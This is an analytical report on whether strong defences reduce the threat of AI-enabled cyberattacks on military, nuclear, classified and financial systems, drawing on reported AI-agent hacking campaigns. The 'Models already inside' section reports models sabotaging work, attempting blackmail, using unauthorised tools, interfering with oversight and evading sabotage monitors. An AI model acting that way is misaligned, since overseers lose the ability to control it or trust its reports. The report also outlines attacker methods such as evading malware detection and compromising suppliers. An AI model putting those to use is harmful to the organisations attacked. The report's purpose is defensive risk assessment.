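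The confirmed thefts are still serious. The operator took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. The operator also took the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. The operator got into email accounts mainly by deceiving their users, which can work even if all the software is up to date. Anthropic does not report that the operator entered a classified network or a weapons system.

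GTG-20006 also weakened monitoring that relies on recognising malicious software. Its AI agents tested its software against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because making new ones took work. Anthropic now thinks that capable attackers could in theory replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. Defenders can still look for suspicious behaviour, such as someone copying an entire mailbox, so an assessor who assumes that an attack would be "caught in time" needs to know which kind of monitoring the target uses.

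In July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems over four days and changed tactics by themselves when they got stuck. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* says they cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the operation also reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies, although "reached" could mean anything from contacting a public website to controlling an internal machine.

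Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that every confirmed path had been opened by familiar failures in how the systems checked identities and how programs connected to each other. If he is right, the agents did the work of a team of hackers but didn't have to defeat a strong defence, even though the target was a government network.

### Ways around a strong defence

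An attacker can sometimes avoid a target's defences by attacking a supplier. According to Anthropic's September report, one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Some of those customers may have had excellent security, but it couldn't protect data the supplier held. GTG-20006 likewise compromised three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests, including Ukrainian officials. An assessor therefore has to consider the weakest organisation with access to the target or its data, as well as the target itself.

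A single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and gained internal access to at least 14. At one of them, the hacktivist tampered with the backups, so restoring from them would have let the hacktivist back in.

Another group, GTG-10007, came closer to attacking strong defences directly. Its members included two Chinese undergraduates, and it used Claude to search around the clock for flaws in security products. One automated search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in a month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a product that detects intruders. It tried to exploit network and security devices belonging to several governments, but Anthropic does not link any confirmed break-in to the new flaws.

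GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, targeted Anthropic to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole AI access keys from one company that works with such models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all of them failed. This is better evidence for strong defences than the firewall campaign, because the attacker had a specific goal and kept trying. But the only account of the failure comes from Anthropic, the target.

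### How attackers use AI

These cases don't show how most attackers use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, where an attacker has to deal with live defences.

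Requests related to finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while requests related to developing tools fell by 12%. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although they say better detection may explain part of the increase.

This risk rating adds up separate scores for the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can get a high rating without a confirmed victim. It doesn't estimate whether an attack would succeed. The rise to 56% suggests that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but it doesn't show that well-defended targets had become easier to break into.

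### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack websites, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The campaign grew to more than 1,200 sites. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, reports that the agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who watched the campaign, estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. Successful attacks typically took around 23 hours.

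The companies' statements suggest that the agents got into less important systems, though the famous names make the victims sound well defended. SharkNinja said the affected site was standalone and held only product support information, and Cummins said an outside supplier ran its affected site. Deere had no indication that the intruder had accessed sensitive information. Companies have reasons to play down a break-in, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken.

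One of the break-ins is more worrying for defenders. The agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through it. The firewall attacker tended to give up when the first approach failed, but these agents could afford to continue because the campaign cost only about $4 per site attempted.

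If one in 1,000 attempts on a better-defended site succeeded, at the same price per attempt, a break-in would cost about $4,000, which many criminals could afford. The real cost would probably be higher, because each attempt on a hardened target would take more computing and defenders would block some attempts.

Other cases from these months also involved many victims per attacker. The Israeli company Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. It then documented a campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

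In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) interviewed experts who attributed the growth in attacks to better coding models, more independent agents and low costs. Their explanation is plausible, but several striking cases don't measure how much attacks have increased. Some of the apparent rise may come from researchers looking harder, and news coverage mixes criminal campaigns with break-ins that AI agents carried out without being told to.

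### Which cases become public

Outsiders learned of many of these campaigns because the attackers were careless with their own files.

| Campaign | How it came to light | What is public about the victims' defences |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude | Nothing specific |
| Firewall devices | The attacker left files on a public server | Weak passwords and exposed management pages, but some well-protected inner systems |
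| Mexican water utility | Researchers recovered the attacker's materials | A login protected the control systems |
| Unit 42's case | The AI agent exposed the attacker's files by accident | Outdated software, with settings or logins that stopped the agent |
| Taiwan's government | Researchers found the attackers' workspace | Familiar failures, according to an outside expert |
| 1,200 websites | The attacker left an AI platform exposed | Little beyond three companies' statements |

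The public cases may make AI look less dangerous to well-defended targets than it is. Attackers who leave their files exposed are probably less skilled than those who don't, and less likely to break into such targets. Successful espionage is also meant to stay secret, and victims cannot report break-ins they never notice.

Unreported failures have the opposite effect. A bank that blocks an AI-assisted attack has little reason to announce it, and may not know that AI was involved. If the public hears about most successful attacks but few failed ones, AI will look more effective than it is. Nobody knows how many failures or successes go unreported, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

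AI developers see only part of how attackers use AI. Forrester argues that only developers can see enough of how attackers use their models, but Anthropic can observe only Claude, and no developer sees an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer. Anthropic also chose the cases in its September report for being notable and novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. Security companies, which published most of the other cases, sell protection against such attacks and so have an interest in emphasising the danger.

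The biggest gap in the evidence for estimating the discount is that victims rarely publish how well they were defended. This is understandable, because a description could help the next attacker or support a lawsuit. But without one, readers tend to infer the strength of a victim's defences from its name or sector, and the Taiwanese case shows that this can be misleading.

### Weak targets or strong ones

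There is direct evidence that AI has mainly widened attacks on weak targets. The firewall attacker left better-defended sites alone, a login stopped the attacker at the water utility, and GTG-50020 never reached the model it wanted. Anthropic found that all the operations in its September report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that AI made it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the effort. Organisations with little money for security are the most exposed to this change. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of GTG-1002 by the policy institute IAPS, says that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up.

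The best argument that AI has also helped attackers break into strong targets starts with GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, which both took information from organisations that most assessors would call well defended. AI gave two undergraduates and their associates a supply of possible zero-days in security products, which few attackers outside governments used to have. The public cases also involve weaker models than the best ones testers have examined. In the September report, Anthropic found no cyberattacks using its Fable or Mythos models, so attackers' failures with older models are weak evidence of what they could do with newer ones.

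The cases up to autumn 2026 better support the first reading. None shows AI enabling an attacker without state backing to break into a target whose strong defences are publicly documented. The successful state campaigns are weaker evidence of a change, because state groups could already break into some well-defended targets.

But the absence of such a case should lower an assessor's estimate only slightly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has enabled this kind of break-in, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing of none should lower the first probability to about 41%. If the chance of the public hearing were 80%, the probability would still be about 17%.

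The cases justify keeping a large discount in estimates of ordinary crime for organisations that have installed updates, protected their logins and limited what an intruder can reach, at least against unskilled attackers using the models of early 2026. They don't justify the same discount for an organisation just because it is a ministry or a large company. They give little guidance about a patient attacker with a model as capable as Mythos Preview or Astra, because no published case yet involves such an attacker.

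## Military systems

A patient attacker with a very capable model would most likely be a state, and states try to get into each other's military systems. The case for a large discount on the estimated threat is strongest for these systems, because they have protections that few companies can match. Many have no connection to the internet, and governments vet the people who use classified networks. Some equipment is so old or specialised that few outsiders understand it. A nuclear launch needs a human order, and a country that traces an attack may answer with force.

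The protections on military systems reduce different numbers in an estimate of expected harm. The threat of retaliation reduces the number of attempts. An air gap makes each attempt less likely to work and also makes attempts harder to carry out, which may matter more. An attack that works one time in 1,000 is a serious threat if it is easy to repeat. If every attempt requires someone to carry a device into a guarded building, the attacker might manage five, with a 0.5% chance that at least one succeeds. Attackers cannot supply human authorisation themselves, so skill at all the other steps gains them nothing unless somebody gives the order.

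The threat of retaliation protects least against attacks short of war. The victim must first work out who was responsible, and the threat does little to deter a model acting against its developer's wishes. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites the intelligence director's 2017 testimony that some adversaries remained undeterred even from attacks in cyberspace. GTG-20006's thefts from a military education institute and makers of drone parts suggest that some adversaries are still undeterred from espionage.

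### Nuclear command

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan separates nuclear decision-making, such as assessing a threat and consulting advisers, from the means of carrying out decisions, which convey a president's authority to the forces. Human authorisation directly blocks an attacker who wants to cause a launch, but not one who wants to stop an order from arriving or mislead the people who decide.

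RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the best-known study to reach a reassuring conclusion, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable quotes its finding on nuclear war that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

That finding depends only partly on how well launch systems are defended. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, explains that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over physical systems such as launch controls, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep running without humans. Only the second depends mainly on launch system defences. Vermeer also argues that humans are so numerous and spread out that some would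 probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead. Better hacking would therefore hardly change RAND's estimate. But an assessor can't cite the study as evidence that nuclear command is hard to break into or that a single launch is unlikely.

Human authorisation is better evidence against a nuclear launch than hardening is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, citing American law and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of that decision. It also predicts that AI will make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. None of these risks requires a break-in, so hardening systems doesn't reduce them.

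NTI (2025), a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, warns that a human decision may be a necessary but not sufficient safeguard, because AI and other new technologies can make the information behind it unreliable. In November 1979, data from an exercise accidentally entered the live American warning system and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Human judgement worked because officers could check directly with the satellites and radars, which the error had not affected and which showed no missiles. An assessor who relies on human authorisation therefore needs to know how many independent sources the decision-makers have, and how long they have to consult them.

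Unusual equipment also helps protect military systems, but governments replace it. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to nuclear forces, and few attackers would have had the parts to practise on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) covers the weaknesses of the main American command systems and the work to modernise them. New equipment can be much more secure, but it is more likely to contain the kinds of software that AI models handle well. No test of a frontier model against nuclear command systems appears to be public, so nobody outside government can say how much protection unusual equipment still provides.

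### Weapon systems

From 2012 to 2017, Pentagon testers found mission-critical cybersecurity flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team went unnoticed for several weeks. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which reported these findings, withheld the names of the systems.

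Many of the officials in charge believed their weapons were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They cited the security controls they had installed or the lack of a direct internet connection. Some who had test results called them unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA rejected this objection because a real adversary has more time and money than a test team, and the extra access makes up for that. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a GAO presentation, listed "discounting results" and "pointing to controls" among the problems the Pentagon had to overcome.

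The tests gave especially little support to the claim that defenders would catch an attack in time. One intrusion detector worked, but it gave so many warnings that operators had stopped paying attention to them. When testers caused a system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another test team deliberately made its activity conspicuous and still went unnoticed. AISI's undefended cyber ranges would have been a reasonably accurate model of these weapons.

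The results may overstate how vulnerable the weapons were once in service, because the systems were still in development and their makers could have fixed the flaws first. However, one programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. The results may also understate the vulnerability, because the tests were short (one team had 41 hours) and mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

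One test official told the GAO that the time needed to break in is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years. That is true of a large state, but for a smaller group, whether an attack is feasible depends on the time and skill it requires, and AI reduces both.

Defences did improve. The Pentagon's test office reported for 2018 that the attackers in its tests were finding some networks harder to penetrate, but it judged that the improvements were not outpacing potential adversaries. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found more testing and better access to experts, but also that three of the five weapons programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

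Updating a weapon is slow even when everyone takes security seriously. Officials from one programme told the GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Thorough testing matters because a faulty update to an aircraft could kill the crew. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular bases. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes the GAO's warning that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without adequate attention to security. Weapons often stay in service for decades, so many of these systems will face attackers using AI models their designers didn't anticipate.

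### Air gaps and classified networks

In 2008, malware spread through American military networks, including classified ones with no direct connection to the internet, after someone plugged an infected removable drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach in 2010, calling it the most significant breach of American military computers ever and blaming a foreign intelligence agency. The clean-up took more than a year. It isn't publicly known whether any secrets left the network, and an air gap can still stop information from getting out after malware has got in.

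Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, showed that an attack across an air gap could also destroy equipment. It reached the computers that controlled Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. The operators' screens showed normal readings, so staff had little reason to suspect an attack. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

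Both cases are evidence against the claim that an air gap keeps every attacker out, but an assessment could still heavily discount the threat from criminals. Stuxnet took an effort on the scale of a state, with detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the software inside. An AI model could reduce the expert labour needed, but it could not physically bring the software into the plant, and its user would find it hard to correct mistakes on a network they couldn't reach.

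The most important recent evidence is an exercise in which American intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested a Mythos model on classified government systems. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Twelve days later, however, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

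Some people online took Warner's remark to mean that Mythos had attacked the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the remark concerned an authorised test and that the NSA had made no official statement about it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

The two accounts differ on the most important point, which is whether the model broke into the systems or only found flaws in them. Neither describes the systems or the access the model started with, or reports whether anyone was defending. The testers presumably connected the model to the networks or gave it the networks' software, in which case the exercise did not test the air gap.

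Even on the weaker account, assessments should discount the risk less for what happens after an attacker gets in. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of getting onto an air-gapped classified network and then a 10% chance of taking control of it. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If an AI model raises the second figure to 90%, about one in 110 succeeds, so the air gap still stops most attacks. But it doesn't stop someone who already has access, so their chance of taking control rises from 10% to 90%.

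Anthropic limits who may use Mythos, but this is only partly reassuring. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, another country might get similar results without Mythos.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, but not how the agency was using it. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems. Defenders can also lose access to such models. By late June, parts of the NSA had lost the newer Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

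Finding flaws also creates work for people who are already busy. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, its chairman, Roger Wicker, said the military's cyber operators were working overtime and that the Pentagon was not ready to produce replacements (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Repairs can also do damage, even on a network that outsiders cannot reach, because it may depend on the same software as everyone else. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that a classified NSA communications network suffered an outage in November, which the intelligence director linked to efforts to fix PHP, software that runs many ordinary websites.

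### Contractors and logistics

An attacker can delay an army without entering a classified network, because the army's fuel, spare parts and transport depend on private companies, many of which need internet connections to do business. In 2014, a Senate inquiry found that hackers linked to China had broken into contractors of the US military's transport command at least 20 times in about a year, and that the command knew of only two of these break-ins.

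Attackers can also get into government systems through contractors. In the theft of American personnel records revealed in 2015, the attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials. They took background information on 21 million people who had gone through security clearance checks, and stayed in the network for at least 14 months. Testers often can't examine this route. In one weapons test the GAO reviewed, the testers were not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, which the system used.

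*As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a US Army scheme that speeds up security approval for its software suppliers and will soon use frontier models for the testing. These tests would turn part of a compliance check into a real test of the product, though they wouldn't show how well the company protects its own offices.

### Four kinds of target

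| Target | Main protection | Public evidence | What better models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Human authorisation, separate networks | No public test of a model | Probably more by misleading people than by causing a launch |
| Weapon systems | Few connections, unusual equipment | Serious flaws in nearly all systems tested from 2012 to 2017 | Attackers need fewer specialists |
| Classified office networks | Separation from the internet, vetted staff | The 2008 breach and conflicting accounts of the Mythos test | Attackers can do more once inside |
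| Contractors and logistics | Ordinary company security | Repeated break-ins before capable AI | Attempts become cheaper and more numerous |

A single discount for "the military" hides differences in how well its systems are protected, and the attacker's goal determines which differences matter. Suppose a state wants to delay the deployment of an army. It has a 0.01% chance of doing so through nuclear command, a 1% chance through a classified planning network and a 20% chance through a shipping contractor. If it tries all three independently, its chance of success is about 21%, almost the same as through the contractor alone. The strong protection of the other two targets hardly reduces the risk. If the state instead wants to launch another state's missile, the shipping contractor is probably useless to it, and a very large discount may be justified.

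An agency's name is an equally poor guide to how well its systems are defended. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, November 2026) describes a breach of a network that the CIA and the intelligence director's office use to gather publicly available information. No classified material leaked. The claims that the CIA was hacked and that its secrets stayed safe may both be accurate, because they are about different networks.

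### Models already inside

All these discounts assume the attacker starts outside the system. One weapon in the GAO's sample kept out remote users, but not insiders or people with physical access. Military agencies are now giving AI models the kind of access insiders have.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider by authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. The Pentagon has put models on networks that hold classified information. Its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and staff can use it to build agents that work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another project will use AI to help manage classification. A model in that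 role could cause a leak without breaking into anything, because one wrong label could let the wrong people read a document.

In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged work, tried to blackmail people, secretly used unauthorised tools and interfered with the systems overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in an agency. Their main point is that most official insider programmes define an insider as a person, so the vetting and monitoring that apply to a new analyst may not apply to a model with the same access.

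Calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable" overstates their similarity. An agency can test a model thousands of times before deployment and record everything it does, which it could never do with an analyst. An air gap also makes it harder for a model to send secrets out, although it doesn't prevent sabotage inside the network.

The model is worse in another respect, because copies of it share the same faults. Suppose a dangerous action needs approval from two people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve it once in 100 million cases. If two copies of one model with the same error rate replace them and fail under the same conditions, both will wrongly approve it once in 10,000 cases. The agency would still record two approvals, but the second would add almost no protection.

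Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They want agencies to keep checking a model's reliability after approving it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. Such testing is useful, but its results go out of date as the developer updates the model and staff use it for new tasks.

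Continuous monitoring can also miss sabotage. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's own monitors in sabotage tests, and an agency may know less about a model than its developer does. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a Senate bill from October would require more reporting on the frontier models the Pentagon uses, but that the bill's guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary.

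## Financial infrastructure

Banks and payment systems have to accept instructions from outsiders all day, so they rely less on isolation than armies, which can keep their most important networks off the internet. They rely more on spotting bad payments and undoing them. When an assessment lowers its estimate of the threat to finance because the targets are well defended, much of that reduction comes from what happens after a break-in.

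### Why finance counts as hardened

Large banks spend heavily on security. JPMorgan Chase, for example, reported in 2019 that it spent nearly $600 million a year. Supervisors inspect banks, order repairs and can fine banks that neglect those repairs.

Supervisors also arrange for skilled people to attack banks. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. An intelligence company works out who would plausibly attack a particular bank, and approved testers imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. The European Central Bank's framework, TIBER-EU, has taken the same approach since 2018. Its attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and testers who get stuck can receive some help to reach the later stages. Since January 2025, EU law has generally required the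 most important financial firms to undergo such a test every three years.

Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, these tests involve a real network and defenders who don't know that an attack is coming. But the results for individual banks are secret, so an outside assessor learns that a bank took the test but not how it did. If the cyber time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would also grow about 200-fold in the three years between tests. Because testers stop short of stealing money or shutting down a live payment service, they learn little about how well the bank would recover.

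Other controls act on the payments. A transaction limit caps how much one account or employee can send. Reconciliation compares two sets of records, such as a bank's own ledger and a statement from another bank, and flags the differences. A bank can also hold a suspicious payment, ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, or stop sending payments altogether. In the formula for expected harm, these controls mostly reduce the damage per success. If limits hold each theft to $10 million, fifty thefts do half as much damage as one theft of $1 billion.

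### Banks, shared suppliers and core systems

For theft from a single bank, the discount for good defences depends mainly on the bank's ability to recover. The bank can trace the payment, other banks will usually help, and its capital can absorb a moderate loss. Stolen customer records can't be recalled, so the discount for them depends on keeping attackers out.

A shared supplier, such as a company that runs software for hundreds of banks, is a different kind of target because each bank relies on it to keep attackers out of a network the bank doesn't control. Recovery also depends on the supplier, unless the bank has a second one ready. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which provided banking systems to small banks across India. The operator of the country's retail payment systems cut C-Edge off, which protected the core system but temporarily left customers of nearly 300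 small banks without access to those payments.

Core payment and settlement systems move money between banks. They admit few members and use tightly controlled networks, so part of their discount rests on keeping attackers out. The rest depends on restarting quickly. Under international standards, operators should plan to resume critical services within two hours of a disruption and to complete the day's settlement. Payments in these systems are usually legally final, so reversing them is much harder than at a single bank. If a false payment settles, someone has to persuade or compel the recipient to return the money.

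How useful it is to be able to halt payments also depends on what the attacker wants. The operator can stop a theft by halting payments, but doing so achieves the goal of a saboteur who wants to stop the country's payments.

### Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

Nobody has claimed that AI played a role in the two best-known thefts. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked into Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 transfer instructions, totalling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its reserves. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million. A bank along the route queried a misspelt name on a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka, and that money came back. The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

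The controls therefore cut the loss to about a twelfth of what the thieves had requested. This was partly luck, since one reason the New York Fed held the other payments was that the Philippine branch's address included the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. Bangladesh Bank's own checks did badly. The thieves struck at the start of the weekend and interfered with the bank's records of the transfers, so its staff took days to understand what had happened.

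On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers first compromised the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer. No bank or court could reverse it. In April, Bybit's chief executive said about 4% of the stolen money had been frozen. Yet Bybit kept processing withdrawals and replaced the missing reserves within days, largely through loans and purchases.

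Bybit's business recovered even though it did not get the stolen money back. A victim can do this only if it is rich enough or others will lend to it. The theft also approached the multi-billion-dollar scale of the banking catastrophe in OpenAI's July card, although a cryptocurrency exchange lacks most of the controls that let banks stop or reverse a payment.

### What frontier AI changes for banks

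In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a short paper titled *A Mythos moment?* In it, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) ask whether models such as Mythos Preview require a fundamental rethink of the robustness of financial infrastructure. The views are their own, not the BIS's, and they do not give a plain yes or no.

One argument for why AI suits attackers is that attacks proceed in a known order, and each stage produces logs, error messages or code that a model can process. The model can quickly check whether a step worked and adjust the next one. On this account, the turning point comes when a model can reliably link steps and adapt them to a target with little human help. Defenders can use the same feedback to anticipate and detect intrusions, so this argument doesn't establish who gains more.

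On costs, Aldasoro and colleagues lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage. A defender has to protect every system all the time, but an attacker needs only one way in, so cheaper tools can favour attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same speed. They estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with several other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

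These prices are per attempt, and a cheap model may never succeed. They are also rough. AISI's figure of $85 for a run of the same length with Opus 4.6 is less than a tenth of the paper's estimate for a later Opus model. But even the highest price is small compared with the possible gain. A thief who could steal $81 million would cover computing costs of $10,000 per attempt by succeeding once in 8,100 attempts. The thief would still need people to launder the money, and thousands of attempts would give a bank many chances to notice.

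The paper expresses the most doubt about patching and monitoring. Payment and trading platforms run on layers of software from many suppliers, which makes both harder. The paper also expresses doubt that firms will search hard enough for flaws on their own. If a hundred banks use the same code, a bank that pays to find a flaw gets only a small part of the benefit. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which suggests that investors doubted existing security products too. This is weak evidence about security, because investors may have expected banks to do more of the work themselves with AI.

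Aldasoro and colleagues say much less about recovery. They warn that disruptions can be "hard to detect and unwind", but they don't test transaction limits, reconciliation or restarts against an AI-assisted attacker. The model results they report come from AISI's tests, not from a bank or payment system. The paper gives an assessor good reasons to lower the part of the discount that rests on keeping attackers out, but few reasons to change the part that rests on recovery.

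### What supervisors have said and done

KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026) describes two advisories from India's central bank. The first went to commercial banks on 27 April, less than three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, and the second covered non-bank payment companies. In May, the finance ministers and central bankers of the G7 promised to share more information and map the risks. By July, some central banks had reportedly questioned banks about their exposure to the new models, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

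In its June note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), the International Monetary Fund worries most about how far one breach could spread, which it calls the "blast radius". It identifies shared digital infrastructure and common service providers as the channels. It also warns that attacks and defences running at machine speed can move faster than people can respond. This matters for recovery because a person usually decides whether to halt a payment system or disconnect a bank.

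Andrew Bailey, who governs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors to warn them about the cyber risks of frontier AI. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports that the letter urged governments and firms to strengthen their resilience before the technology outpaced existing safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, the FSB wanted better response, recovery and handling of flaws, and told the industry to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

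In a statement, British authorities encouraged firms to use automated defences that can respond about as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to track flaws in their suppliers' products and in open-source software (Digital Watch, *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*). The Financial Conduct Authority then reviewed several firms and warned that frontier models may expose weaknesses in firms' existing arrangements (Linklaters, *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*).

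Supervisors are less sure about the size of the problem. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, acknowledges in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that data on real-world use are limited, though it finds the available evidence on flaw-finding consistent. Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, considers the balance between AI-driven attack and defence uncertain. It adds that banks that use AI to fix flaws faster can't be sure how good the fixes are. A bad fix to a payment system can cause the kind of outage the bank was trying to prevent.

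These statements suggest that supervisors think the discount for strong defences is least secure at shared suppliers and in recoveries that wait for human decisions. None of them includes measurements showing that a core payment system has weakened.

### The Indian payment thefts

The first official account of AI-assisted theft from many financial firms comes from India. On 9 October 2026, CERT-In, the government agency that responds to cyberattacks, warned about criminals misusing the interfaces through which firms send payments, and it had updated the warning by early November. It called the campaign Crafty Falcon. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists targets including non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges.

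The agency claimed that AI played a role in this campaign. It wrote in an advisory that AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact "from days to a few hours", as quoted in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). India's cybercrime centre put the unauthorised transactions at multiple crores of rupees (a crore is ten million rupees, or a little over $100,000). The total and the victims' names are not public. The money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen funds, and quickly moved out through ordinary payment systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026).

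A faster attack is especially hard to catch where checks run on a schedule, as many financial checks do. An intruder who needs three hours instead of three days can usually finish between two daily reviews. CERT-In also found that the attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves had done ten years earlier.

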